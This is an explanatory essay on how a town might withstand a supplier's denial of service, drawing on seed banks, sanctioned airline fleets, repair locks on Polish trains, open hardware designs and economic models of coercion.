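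Old varieties don't always do better without bought inputs. *Breeding improves wheat productivity under contrasting agrochemical input levels* (Voss-Fels et al., 2019) reports trials in Germany of 191 wheat varieties from about fifty years of European breeding. The newer varieties yielded more, even with less fertiliser and no fungicide. These results are weak evidence of how varieties would perform in a Syrian drought. A council could find out which do best on its own land by growing several for a few seasons without fertiliser or irrigation.

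Every variety needs some nutrients. Harvesting three tonnes of wheat grain from a hectare removes about 60 kilograms of nitrogen. Beans or clover can put nitrogen back, but the field produces no wheat while they grow.

### The bank and the barn

The Svalbard vault held 1,401,285 samples by June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). If each sample contained 500 seeds as heavy as wheat grains, the seeds would weigh 28 tonnes in total, enough to feed the example town for a little over a day. Seed banks exist to preserve crop variety, and growing large amounts of food from their samples takes a long time.

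Syria recently received 231 samples of bread wheat from the John Innes Centre in Britain. They came from a collection that the Cambridge researcher Arthur Watkins gathered in 32 countries about a century ago. Multiplying the seed and completing the paperwork took more than a year. Syrian scientists now expect to spend one or two years evaluating the samples, about seven years breeding from them and another seven on trials before farmers get a new variety (SANA's *بذورٌ جُمعت قبل قرن* (2026)). In an emergency they could skip most of this and multiply whatever grew well, but they would still start from a few grams.

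Farmers who save seed have tonnes of it, already suited to their fields. They test it every year by planting it, which also keeps up their skills in growing and selecting it. But they can lose their seed if a crop fails everywhere at once. If a harvest fails completely one year in ten, a farmer who keeps only the next year's seed will lose it after ten years on average. One who keeps two years' worth will lose it only after two failures in a row, which takes about 110 years on average if failures are independent. The extra seed takes up 5 per cent of one harvest and has to be regularly replaced with fresh seed.

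Neighbours provide similar insurance. The Syrian project belongs to a network of hundreds of farmers who send one another seed. During the war, people smuggled some of that seed across borders and into besieged areas. Seed is much harder to blockade than diesel, because a pocketful is enough to start a crop.

Farmers who all prefer the same productive variety may let the others die out, and a new disease could then destroy the whole crop. Only a seed bank is likely to have kept an unpopular variety that resists the disease. Banks have their own weaknesses, including their dependence on funding. *Famed Russian Seed Bank Now Is Withering* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that the institute whose staff had protected its seeds through the siege of Leningrad was in decline and short of funds. For a town facing a denial of food, farmers' saved seed matters more in the first years, but a small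 bank becomes more valuable the longer the denial lasts.

### The Leningrad collection

In 1941 the institute in Leningrad held about a quarter of a million samples. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov had gathered them from around the world after starving staff ate an earlier collection in the famine of 1921, according to *The Forbidden Garden of Leningrad*, a London Review of Books review of a book by Simon Parkin. Vavilov was by then in a Soviet prison, where he died of starvation in 1943.

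German troops encircled the city on 8 September 1941, before the institute could evacuate. A freight car with more than 100,000 of the institute's samples stood on one siding after another for over six months. That winter the daily ration for office workers fell to 125 grams of bread, half of it bran. Aleksandr Shchukin, a specialist in groundnuts, died at his desk holding a packet of almonds. The head of the rice section died in his office among several thousand packets of rice. The review reports at least 19 deaths among the botanists, and Loskutov reports more than 20 among all the specialists and scientists.

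The seed could have saved the staff, but there was too little to save the city. The freight car's load weighed 5 tonnes with its packaging, and the potato collection weighed about 2 tonnes. Together they would have provided less than 3 grams for each of the city's two and a half million people, or up to 100 kilograms for each of the 70 or so staff who stayed, enough for more than six months at half a kilogram a day.

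The staff might not have had to choose between the seed and their lives. The packets in the freight car held 20 to 50 grams each, and staff had thought 100 wheat grains, about 4 grams, enough to carry a variety to safety. If the packets on the shelves were similar, people could have eaten most of the grain in each and kept the variety. This would have been risky, because rats were eating the seed, damp was killing it and nobody knew when they could sow again. A larger sample was safer because it could still produce a few plants if most of its seeds died.

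In the spring of 1942 some staff proposed eating flax seed that had passed its expected six-year life. Nikolai Ivanov, the bean specialist, refused because some of it might still grow. The absent director had telegraphed an order to "spare nothing to support people", but Ivanov prevailed. The staff did eat peas from a new crop. They had set aside about 40 kilograms of the regrown seed, and each person got 30 sprouted peas a day against scurvy. Farmers do the same when they eat their harvest but keep some back as seed.

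The potatoes had to be planted every year because the tubers last only one winter. Vadim Lekhnovich, their curator, walked an hour and a half each way, twice a day, to keep a stove burning in the cellar. Each spring he and Olga Voskresenskaya planted the collection outside the city within range of German guns, and in the autumn of 1942 he guarded one field for 38 nights. Nearly all the 6,000 potato samples survived. The institute had also flown a full duplicate set to the Urals in March 1942, along with about 40,000 packets of seed. Duplicates make it easier to justify eating the originals, but most of the deaths from hunger had already happened by then.

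About 40,000 samples, roughly a sixth of the collection, were lost to vermin or failed to germinate. Breeders later used the rest to develop Bezostaya 1, a productive winter wheat, and dozens of potato varieties. By 1967, farmers had planted 100 million acres of Russian land with seed derived from the institute's collection. According to the review, nobody knows how Russian harvests would have turned out without the collection, so the lives it saved cannot be counted.

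The town's choice would be simpler, because its 420 tonnes of seed would all be ordinary wheat. Eating it before sowing would provide 19 more days of food but lose a harvest of 8,400 tonnes. Hungry people might still eat it if they did not expect to live until the harvest. Sowing in autumn removes much of the temptation, since the seed is in the ground before the winter stores run low. Seed potatoes have to stay in the cellar until spring, so the council would need to keep them locked up and have enough other food to last until planting.

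## Blocked repair and open hardware designs

Unlike wheat, which produces seed for the next crop, a tractor does not produce its own replacement parts. If the maker stops selling parts and service, the farmer can use the tractor only until an essential part breaks. The farmer then has to find a replacement elsewhere, take one from another tractor or make one.

Airlines in Iran and Russia have tried all of these, because sanctions restrict the sale of aircraft, parts and maintenance to them. *Clipped Wings?* (Salisbury, 2023), a study of air forces under arms embargoes, ranks the possible responses by difficulty: storing spares beforehand, stripping old aircraft, looking for other sellers, making spares at home, copying existing aircraft and designing new ones. Salisbury also found that no embargo had ever cut off all supplies, so these fleets show how machines fare when their owners can still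 get some parts.

### Airline fleets under sanctions

About half of Iran's airliners have stood idle for years. The Washington Institute reported that Iran's airlines flew 156 of about 300 aircraft in 2019, and that another 8 per cent of the fleet was forecast to drop out of service each year. At that rate, about 103 of the 156 would still have been flying five years later. But Iran had 180 of its 330 aircraft in service in March 2024, according to Iran International's *Iran Suffers From Lack Of Airliners Due To Sanctions* (2024).

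Iran did better than the forecast partly by acquiring whole aircraft, which also serve as complete sets of spares. In December 2025 Mahan Air, the country's second-largest airline, received five Boeing 777s once flown by Singapore Airlines and its subsidiary (bne IntelliNews, *Iran executes major sanctions bypass with five Boeing 777s*, 2025). At least three more arrived in summer 2026. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Grounds Iranian Airlines with Sweeping Sanctions Action*, they came from retired fleets, and a company in the United Arab Emirates obtained temporary registrations for them on the way.

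The 2026 war did more sudden damage. The head of Iran Air said at a press conference that the country had about 140 working airliners before the war, and that the bombing hit about 80 and destroyed about 40, according to ABC Color's *La aviación comerical iraní sufre una grave escasez de aviones* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Iran says 20-30 planes destroyed during war with US, Israel* gives a lower figure for the number destroyed, from the same press conference. In September the United States threatened to punish anyone abroad who fuelled Iranian airliners or let them land. Spare parts could not have prevented the fall in daily flights at Tehran's international airport from 80 or 90 to 41, which Khaleej Times' *Cancelled flights, exemptions* (2026) reports.

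Russia lost its main suppliers of aircraft parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025) reports that about 80 per cent of Russia's 865 civil aircraft were imported. S7, the largest private airline, had bought about 90 per cent of its spare parts from the United States and Europe. That share fell to 3 per cent, and sellers in the Emirates, Turkey and China filled much of the gap. At one point a fifth of S7's parts came through the Maldives. Couriers carried one type of navigation unit, which weighs 11 kilograms, to Russia in their suitcases, and it often sold for about twice the market price.

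Aircraft engines have also reached Russia despite sanctions. An Indian trading firm paid about $17 million for two used engines stored in Canada, under a contract that banned their resale to Russia. Within two months it had sold them to a Russian airline for about $24 million, according to iDNES.cz's *Bezzubé sankce. Rusům se stále daří držet boeingy i airbusy ve vzduchu*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The article also reports that Russian carriers had 838 aircraft in service at the end of April 2026, and that the number of Airbus and Boeing aircraft had barely fallen since 2023. Ukrainian intelligence had warned that Russia's fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026 (RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025)).

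In June the Russian newspaper Kommersant published a less favourable count, with 130 of the 673 aircraft at the 11 largest airlines out of service, according to Info.sk's *Rusko*. The two counts agree only if smaller carriers fly nearly 300 aircraft or if the 838 include some idle aircraft. The share on the ground is about twice the normal rate, and Russia has asked Vietnam to lend it aircraft with crews and maintenance (Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026)).

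Russian airlines with more of the newest Western aircraft have had the most trouble, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). S7 had grounded 32 jets of the recent A320neo family, nearly a third of its fleet, because of engine problems. Yet its workshop has repaired 380 engines since 2022, 317 of them for other airlines, according to DCNews' *Rusia a ocolit embargoul occidental în aviație prin reparații proprii*. Most were older Western types, and S7 added another older type in 2025 (Aviation Week's *Russia’s S7 Says It Mastered Repairs Of Another Western Turbofan*). The workshop evidently can't repair the newest engines. For the town, this is a reason to prefer an older pump that local mechanics understand over a more efficient one that only its maker can repair.

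Replacing the Western aircraft has gone badly. Russia planned to deliver 15 home-built airliners in 2025 and delivered one, according to Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät*.

Fleet numbers also don't show the loss of safety. Russian airlines made 2,000 flights with expired parts in 2022, and reported malfunctions tripled in 2023. From 2023 to 2025 the authorities barred more than 480 aircraft, about half the passenger fleet, from flying for safety violations, and recorded falsified maintenance. Re: Russia describes an airliner that took off without a full set of oxygen cylinders, even though fuel had leaked as its engine started. In Iran, officials withdrew 41 old McDonnell Douglas jets over possible engine defects (Kleine Zeitung's *Iran nimmt mehr als 40 Passagierflugzeuge aus dem Betrieb*). Owners can make machines last longer by accepting more danger. A waterworks could do the same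 with a worn chlorine doser, and people could fall ill while all its pumps were still running.

### Why stripping machines for parts eventually fails

Technicians in Russia were stripping a nearly new Airbus A350 for parts by August 2022, according to The Moscow Times (2022). The government later legalised this. Stripping works because a machine that breaks down usually has one faulty part and many good ones.

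Suppose each of the town's 100 pumps has ten essential parts, and each part fails on average once in 30 years of use. A pump then breaks down about every three years. If nobody moves parts between pumps, the town loses a pump with every failure. If mechanics strip broken pumps for parts, the town loses only one pump when ten break down, each from the failure of a different part, because one broken pump can supply the parts to repair the other nine.

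| Years without new parts | Pumps working, no stripping | Pumps working, ideal stripping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 94 |
| 5 | 19 | 85 |
| 10 | 4 | 72 |
| 20 | 0 | 51 |
| 40 | 0 | 26 |

If the town needs 60 pumps to survive, stripping broken ones for parts lets it keep that many running for about 15 years instead of about 18 months. But the stock of good parts is finite. Mechanics can only move parts between pumps, and each failure leaves the town with one fewer good part.

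Real fleets do worse than this because some parts break during removal and one kind will run short before the others. The calculation also assumes identical pumps, whereas a town that bought five makes to avoid depending on one supplier would have five smaller pools of parts. Parts of the same age tend to wear out together, and a design fault affects every part with that design. If all the engines on S7's A320neo jets had the same fault, S7 could not fix the jets by swapping engines among them. Stripping is therefore most useful against random failures in a large, uniform fleet.

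### Machines that refuse other people's repairs

A machine's software may stop it from running after an outsider has repaired it, even if every part works. The best-documented case concerns Impuls passenger trains, which the Polish company Newag built for a regional railway in Lower Silesia. The trains needed a major overhaul after about a million kilometres, and an independent workshop, SPS, won the contract. SPS followed the manual and reassembled the first train in 2022, but the train would not move, although its computer reported that it was ready.

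SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They copied the software from the trains' control computers and compared the memory of trains that ran with the memory of trains that did not. They reported at a hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2023 that some versions of the software locked a train after it had stood still for too long. Others contained the coordinates of independent workshops and locked a train that had spent at least ten days at one. Replacing certain components could also trigger a lock. The researchers found a sequence of cab controls, not mentioned in the manual, that unlocked some trains.

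Newag denies installing the locks and has sued the researchers and the workshop. The railway got its trains back because it owned them, the workshop had access to the computers, and a few unusually skilled people spent a summer on the problem. A town might have none of these advantages. An operator that could still reach the machines remotely, like the maker of the disabled solar inverters, could also lock them again.

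Lawmakers have begun to restrict such locks. The European Union's right-to-repair directive, which applies from 31 July 2026, requires makers of certain household goods, including washing machines and phones, to repair them at a reasonable price. It also forbids contract terms, hardware and software that obstruct repair, unless the maker has a legitimate reason such as protecting intellectual property. In the United States, Oregon bans some forms of "parts pairing", in which a device rejects a working part because the maker has not approved its serial number. A Colorado law covers farm machinery. Federal copyright law still forbids breaking many software locks, with temporary exemptions for repairing equipment such as vehicles and medical devices. The exemptions don't allow anyone to sell tools for breaking the locks.

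Most of these laws don't cover trains or waterworks, and a duty to supply parts does little against a company or state that ignores courts. The laws can help more before a denial, by giving owners access to manuals, tools and spares while the maker still wants their business. The council would have to negotiate the same access for its waterworks, along with the program's source code and a way to install a changed version without the operator's approval. Its own staff should then install a changed version, because an untested method may not work.

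### What a complete design contains

A town that can't get parts from the maker could build from an *open hardware* design, which anyone may study, change, make and sell. But "open" only means that the design is published and people may use it, and many published designs are incomplete. To build a water pump with an electronic controller, someone outside the project would need at least the following.

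| Part of the design | What it tells the builder | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | The shape, size and material of each part | The builder has to measure an existing pump |
| Parts list | Which items to buy, and which substitutes will do | One unavailable seal stops the work |
| Tolerances | How far each size may differ from the drawing | The shaft jams or wobbles |
| Test procedure | What pressure and flow the finished pump must reach | A faulty pump goes into service |
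| Firmware | The controller's program and how to install it | The motor never starts |

Some parts must be made to tight tolerances. A shaft that turns in a 20-millimetre hole might have to measure between 19.980 and 19.993 millimetres across. That range is about a fifth of the thickness of a human hair, so the workshop needs both a good lathe and an instrument that can measure the result.

The design doesn't supply the lathe, the steel or the electricity. It also leaves out much of the know-how, a gap the makers of Fogbank found in their own records. If the files open only in a program that checks a licence over the internet, the company behind that program can make them unreadable. The council can guard against this by exporting the drawings to plain formats, printing a copy and keeping a computer that works offline.

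### The printer that prints half of itself

RepRap is the best-known attempt to give an open design some closure. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. The printer melts a plastic thread, called filament, and builds objects from it in thin layers. In 2008 Bowyer's team completed a working copy with plastic parts printed on another RepRap.

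The early RepRaps could print about half of their own parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. A hypothetical printer with 50 printed parts, 50 other components and 300 fasteners prints 50 per cent of its parts by the project's method, but only 12.5 per cent if fasteners count. If the printed plastic weighs one kilogram and the whole machine seven, the printed share by weight is 14 per cent. The printer makes none of the motors, heaters or electronics it needs to run. A later design, Snappy, replaced screws with parts that clip together and reached about 73 per cent by its designer's count, but it still needed bought motors and chips.

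Mail-order motors and circuit boards nevertheless allowed RepRap to spread quickly. In *RepRap – the replicating rapid prototyper* (2011), Jones and colleagues estimated that people had built about 4,500 machines in two and a half years. If all of them had descended from one printer, their number would have doubled every two and a half months, far faster than the yearly doubling the NASA team assumed for its lunar factory.

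Most buyers have since moved to factory-made printers, which are cheaper and easier to use. In January 2025 Bambu Lab, one of the largest makers, announced software that would require the company's authorisation for some ways of controlling its printers. After customers objected, it offered a mode that left local control open. A town that wants printers as a reserve would do better with machines it can repair and run offline, even if they are slower.

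### Open Source Ecology's fifty machines

Marcin Jakubowski, a physicist who took up farming in Missouri, had a tractor that kept breaking down, so he decided to design one that he could build and repair himself. His organisation, Open Source Ecology, then chose 50 machines that together should support a small modern community. They include a tractor, a brick press, a bread oven, a wind turbine, a 3D printer and a furnace.

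In a 2011 talk Jakubowski reported prototypes of eight of the 50 and hoped to finish the set within a few years. Fifteen years later the set is still incomplete. The organisation has built more prototypes, some in several versions, and much of its recent work has been on a low-cost house. Its press for making building blocks from soil is among the most mature designs, and people elsewhere have built copies.

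A competent welder can assemble the tractor and brick press from steel, hydraulic pumps and engines sold by ordinary suppliers. Progress has been slowest on the planned machines that the set would most need for full closure, which would roll steel, draw wire and extract aluminium from clay so that a community could make its own materials. These are much harder to build at village scale, and the organisation has no complete, working chain of them. A prototype is also weak proof, and a town would want to know that strangers had built the machine from the documents alone and run it through several seasons.

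For now, the set would help a town turn steel and engines it already has into a tractor. This could still be valuable, since scrap cars and steel beams are common and a coercer can't easily take them back.

### Stethoscopes and tourniquets in Gaza

Glia, a medical charity, has made open hardware designs in Gaza, which is under blockade. Its founder, Tarek Loubani, a Palestinian-Canadian emergency doctor, worked there in 2012, when hospitals were so short of stethoscopes that doctors pressed an ear to patients' chests. Glia designed a stethoscope that a cheap 3D printer can make for about $3 in materials, while a good commercial model can cost more than $100.

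Pavlosky and colleagues tested the printed stethoscope in a 2018 *PLOS ONE* paper. They found that it carried sounds of different pitches about as well as the Littmann Cardiology III, a respected commercial model. The test was acoustic and didn't measure how often doctors would miss a heart murmur. Besides the printed parts, the stethoscope needs silicone tubing, earpieces and a thin plastic disc, which users can cut from a report cover. A parts list should mention substitutes like this.

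Glia's tourniquet, a strap that stops severe bleeding from an arm or leg, is a more demanding product. The user tightens it by twisting a rod, and if the rod snaps, the patient may bleed to death. Gaza workshops made them during the border protests of 2018 for less than $10 each, compared with about $30 for a leading commercial model. The evidence that they work is weaker than the evidence for the stethoscope, and comes mostly from Glia's own testing and from field use. Print quality varies with the plastic, the temperature and the settings, so someone must test samples from every batch.

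Israeli restrictions also made 3D printers hard to import. Mohammed Abu Matar, an engineer in Gaza, built one from open plans and whatever parts were available, then used it to print medical devices. The designs reached Gaza over the internet despite the blockade, at almost no cost.

Printer filament is a finite stock, though a compact one. If a tourniquet takes 30 grams of plastic, a one-kilogram spool makes about 33 of them, and 100 spools make more than 3,300. The same spools could become stethoscopes or pipe fittings if needs changed. Workshops can shred and melt waste plastic into new filament, but dirt and repeated heating weaken it, which matters more for a tourniquet than for a stethoscope.

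Power is a smaller obstacle. A printer that draws 100 watts for five hours uses half a kilowatt-hour, which a couple of solar panels can supply on a sunny day. Gaza's only power station ran out of fuel on 11 October 2023, after Israel stopped the territory's outside supply, and a workshop without panels or a battery could no longer print. Gaza's experience suggests that open designs can replace some simple, scarce devices for as long as people have plastic, electricity and a building to work in.

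### Open chips without a factory

Almost every machine in this section contains chips, and chips are the hardest thing for a town to make. Getting chip designs is no longer the main obstacle. RISC-V, a set of processor instructions that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, is free to use, and engineers have published complete processor designs based on it. In 2020 Google and the American chipmaker SkyWater released the design rules for one of SkyWater's production processes, and a student can now design a working chip with free software.

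The student still has to send the files to a factory. Many small projects used Efabless, a company that combined designs from many customers on shared wafers. When it ran out of money and closed in March 2025, customers still had their designs but had to wait or find another way to get them made.

A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. Workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away the exposed areas, add tiny amounts of other elements and repeat the cycle many times. Each step needs chemicals, furnaces or vacuum pumps, and a speck of dust can ruin the result.

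Sam Zeloof, working alone in his parents' garage in New Jersey with second-hand and home-made equipment, made a chip with six transistors in 2018 and one with 100 in 2021. He reported making 15 of the larger chips, of which at least one worked completely and others mostly worked. Intel's first microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors of similar size.

Going from 100 transistors to 2,300 is hard because nearly every transistor has to work. If one 100-transistor chip in 15 is perfect and faults are independent, about 97.3 per cent of the transistors work. At that rate, the chance that all 2,300 would work is around 1 in 10²⁷. For half of the larger chips to be perfect, no more than about one transistor in 3,300 could fail. Real faults tend to cluster, which improves the odds, but a garage process would still have to become far cleaner and more consistent.

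Others have worked on the equipment. Students at Carnegie Mellon University run the Hacker Fab, which publishes designs for low-cost chipmaking tools and has used them to make simple transistors. In Japan, a programme called Minimal Fab developed narrow machines that process half-inch wafers without a large clean room. These are real production tools, but a town could not repair them without the specialist firms that make them. Zeloof co-founded Atomic Semi in 2022 to build small, fast chip factories. As of 2026, there seems to be no public example of a small workshop making a useful microcontroller from a bare wafer. Such a workshop would still depend on the wafer and the chemicals as hidden inputs.

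The town can avoid much of the problem by using controls that don't need chips. A float and a mechanical switch can turn a pump on when the tank is low, as they did before microchips. Where the town does need chips, it can store spares, and open designs reduce the number required. Suppose it has 20 kinds of machine, each with its own controller, and expects one controller of each kind to fail over ten years. If every spare fits only one kind, the town needs 88 spares to be 95 per cent sure of not running short. If one programmable board with open firmware can run all 20, it needs only 28, because it can decide after a failure which machine a board will control. The boards still come from a distant factory.

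### What a file is worth without a toolmaker

Unlike a physical reserve, a design doesn't run out with use, copying it costs almost nothing, and a thousand towns can hold the same one. A coercer that wants to remove it has to find every copy. Improvements spread as easily as the original, so a workshop that develops a better seal can send the design to all the others by radio or on a memory stick.

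The objection to open hardware designs is that a design alone does not provide a service. In the spring of 2020, when hospitals feared that Covid-19 would leave them short of ventilators, hundreds of groups worked on open versions, but few of these ever treated patients. Teams could publish a drawing in days, but they still had to find sensors and valves, test the machine and persuade doctors and regulators that it was safe.

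An incident in northern Italy that March suggests that the capacity to build and test hardware is scarcer than the designs for it. A hospital near Brescia was running out of a small plastic valve for its breathing equipment, and the supplier could not deliver in time. Engineers from a local firm, Isinnova, had no design file, so they measured a valve, drew their own version and had working copies printed within about a day. Their skills and tools made up for the missing file, while the ventilator files were not enough without parts and tests. But a valve is a single piece of plastic, and measuring a whole pump or an engine would take the same people months.

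A design's main value is the time it saves a toolmaker, which grows with the machine's complexity. If a machinist could make a pump in two weeks from good drawings but would need six months to work it out alone, the drawings shorten the denial by more than five months, and the bridging stock can cover that much less time. If nobody in town can run a lathe, the drawings save no time until someone learns. The council should collect the files anyway because they are nearly free, but it should spend most of its money on the lathe, the steel and the machinist's apprentice.

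## How the coercer can respond

The operator will eventually notice a council that buys a lathe, trains an apprentice and keeps seed wheat in several barns. The operator can then wait for these reserves to fail, cut off something they depend on, destroy them, tempt people to stop using them, or make deals with residents who have none.

Even a small reserve gives the coercer a reason to act. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) shows that a coercer's power rises disproportionately as it approaches full control of an input. The paper's formula for the loss from a cut-off can be applied to one service, such as payments, that people buy from either the coercer or a local provider. With β at 0.9 and σ at 3, a coercer with 99 per cent of the spending can reduce the service by 87 per cent. With 90 per cent of the spending it can reduce it by 65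 per cent, and with 81 per cent by 53 per cent. Raising the local share from 1 to 10 per cent therefore helps almost twice as much as raising it from 10 to 19 per cent.

The formula assumes that people can buy as much as they like from the local provider once the coercer has gone, so a small alternative that can't grow removes less leverage than the formula gives. A payment system might take on thousands of new customers within weeks, but a solar installation can't expand to run more pumps if the coercer makes the panels.

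Russia is the main real example. After it seized Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect. Continued oil sales also helped Russia. China and India took 26 per cent of its crude exports in 2021 and nearly 75 per cent in early 2023.

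### Waiting

A coercer that waits loses the business it turns away, which is usually much less than the target loses. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, modelled the effect of ending trade within each of 3,160 pairs of economies. In the median pair, one side would lose more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. A break with the United States would cost Canada or Mexico about a tenth of its activity, and the United States about 1 per cent or less. Most of this imbalance comes from size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. The model holds prices fixed and covers only the first shock, so it can't show who would be better placed after ten years.

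Coercers also choose whom to confront. In 32 of 36 sanctions that governments started between 1998 and 2022, the side that acted was the stronger one by the same measure. A town can expect its coercer to be able to wait a long time.

A coercer that waits a long time can still lose its customer. *From imposition to lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) found that sanctions cut trade between the sanctioning and sanctioned countries by more than half on average. Trade largely recovers after short sanctions, but long ones can reduce it permanently. Suppose the operator makes €2 million a year from the town. If it denies service for a year and the town then comes back, it loses €2 million. If the town leaves for good, the operator loses a yearly income worth about €40 million at a 5 per cent discount rate, which may be more than the land it wanted is worth.

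Cutting off one town can frighten a water supplier's other customers into obedience, but it can also persuade them to build their own waterworks. Anton Peez argues in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* (2026) that Western sanctions are becoming less likely to succeed partly because potential targets are moving away from the dollar. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a dominant power can gain by credibly limiting its demands, because this keeps other countries in its network.

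### Cutting hidden inputs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe two advantages of controlling a hub that many others depend on. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) summarises them as the "chokepoint effect" (the power to deny access) and the "panopticon effect" (the information that passes through the hub). The town's operator has both. If the workshop orders bearings online and the operator's lorries deliver them, the operator can see from the delivery records which part the workshop can't make.

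If a reserve has 20 hidden inputs and the operator has a 10 per cent chance of finding each, the operator has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one to cut. With five hidden inputs, the chance falls to 41 per cent. The council's search for weak points can also help the operator if staff record the results on a system the operator runs.

Cutting off an input is harder when others also sell it. The operator would have to stop every bearing dealer from supplying the town, directly or through a neighbour. States do this by threatening third parties. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for handling transactions for countries under US sanctions. *Economic Sanctions*, a review by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), cites an estimate that Cubans have lost considerably more from the effect of US sanctions on other countries' trade with Cuba than from the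 loss of trade with the United States itself. Few private companies have comparable power over third parties.

Targets also adapt. According to research cited in the review, sanctions led Iran to increase production in some farming sectors by up to 30 per cent. A coercer may have to keep looking for new inputs to cut off as the target replaces the old ones.

The coercer can also leave a strong reserve alone and threaten something else. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across many relationships. A town that has its own water but depends on the coercer to make payments and bring in food would still have to consider the coercer's demand.

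### Damaging or seizing the reserve

Destroying a reserve can be quick, but it turns a dispute over supply into an attack. A company that burned the town's barns would face the police, and a state that bombed them would be starting a war. The operator may avoid some of these consequences if it can disable equipment remotely and call the result a fault. Seizing a reserve is harder, because someone then has to guard and run it, and the people who know how to run it probably work for the town.

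States sometimes accept the losses of war rather than wait for sanctions to work. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies imposed extensive sanctions and then went to war. Economists tended to expect the sanctions to force Iraq out within a year, but the war began before that prediction could be tested.

Reserves that can reproduce have an advantage when a coercer attacks them. Suppose the town divides its seed equally among 20 barns, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is 88 per cent. If one does, and each sowing returns 20 times as much seed, the town can replace its whole seed reserve in one harvest, provided people have other food that season and don't eat the crop. If the barns had held diesel, one surviving barn would leave the town with a twentieth of its fuel and no way to make more.

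This assumes the attacker has to find each barn separately. If the attacker obtained a list of all 20, every one could be lost. A drought could also prevent the surviving seed from growing.

### Offering the service back

The coercer can also make the reserve seem unnecessary. Suppose the operator restores water for most of the day at half the old price and says it will discuss the rest later. Residents stop paying for the hand-run plant, the crew finds other work, and the operator can cut the supply again two years later with more leverage. To do this, the operator has to offer the discount and wait.

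Clayton and colleagues' theory explains why a coercer would do this. In their model, governments first set policies for their own firms. The dominant country, or hegemon, then tells each foreign firm to meet its demands or lose access to its services. The hegemon gains leverage by making its own service more attractive or the firm's alternatives worse.

The model covers services that work better as more people use them, such as payment systems. The strength of this effect is ξ, and a planner who cared about everyone would subsidise each service by a fraction ξ/(1 + ξ) of its price. The hegemon wants the same subsidy for its own service, but for the target's home service it prefers a tax of

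ξ/(1 + ξ) × (x₀/x − 1)

times the price, where x is how much of the home service a firm uses now and x₀ how much it would use if the hegemon cut it off. If ξ is 0.25 and a firm would use three times as much after a cut-off, the planner would subsidise the home service by 20 per cent and the hegemon would tax it by 40 per cent. In practice, the hegemon could make access to its own service conditional on using less of the local one. A low price from the operator can therefore be a real benefit to the town, and the danger lies in what happens to the hand-run plant.

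Each country in the basic model responds by refusing the hegemon's service altogether and subsidising its own. All are worse off than they would be without coercion, because they lose the benefits of a shared system. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the hegemon would otherwise take the whole gain from sharing. In their later article, Clayton and colleagues recommend developing alternatives only for the few inputs where dependence is greatest.

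A government can protect a minimum amount of local production without refusing cheap supplies. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) proposes that importers surrender a certificate for each unit they bring in. Exporters earn certificates, and the government auctions a fixed number of additional ones. If a country uses 100 units and the government auctions 80 certificates, imports can exceed exports by at most 80, so the country must produce at least 20 units, however cheap imports become. The scheme can also require certificates for local production that relies on fragile foreign inputs. It depends on honest records and on the government not auctioning more certificates when prices rise.

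### Making separate deals

The coercer can also approach people one at a time. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) that a coercer can exploit the difference between what a concession costs the firm that makes it and what it is worth to the coercer. If the operator offers each shop a small discount to stop selling hand-made bread, the shop gives up almost nothing. When enough shops accept, the hand bakery closes and the town loses its reserve, for much less than the council would have asked for the same concession.

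People who hold no reserve are the easiest to win over. If local wells supply 28,000 of the town's 40,000 residents, the operator could offer to reconnect the other 12,000 once they elect a council that will sign over the land. The operator would need to be able to supply some streets and not others, and it would have to keep rewarding these residents to keep their loyalty. Neighbours with wells could undermine the offer by sharing their water.

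States make similar choices. Bhattathiripad and Veetil also examined nine cases in which a country retaliated against sanctions, and found that the retaliating country was the stronger side in only three. That country was Russia in all three, including when it cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria in 2022. Russia was weaker than the coalition that had sanctioned it, but stronger than the one or two members it retaliated against. Towns that share an operator could agree in advance to supply whichever of them the operator cuts off first.

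### Whether holding out changes the outcome

A reserve that only delays surrender can leave the town worse off. Suppose a denial costs the town €2 million a month and the operator wants land worth €40 million. A council that holds out for a year and then gives in loses €64 million, rather than the €40 million it would have lost by signing at once. If the operator would not relent before the end of the year, refusing is worthwhile only when the chance that it relents then is above 60 per cent. If reserves cut the monthly cost to €0.5 million, a chance above 15 per cent is enough.

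Studies of sanctions give some idea of that chance. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, imposed sanctions achieve their aims in about a quarter of cases. When threats are included, targets change their policies in more than half of cases. The second figure is higher because the targets most likely to give in often do so before sanctions start. For example, if 40 of 100 threatened countries yield at once and 15 of the other 60 yield later, the success rate is 55 per cent overall but 25 per cent for imposed sanctions. A visible reserve may therefore make the most difference before a denial begins, when a council without a reserve would have signed.

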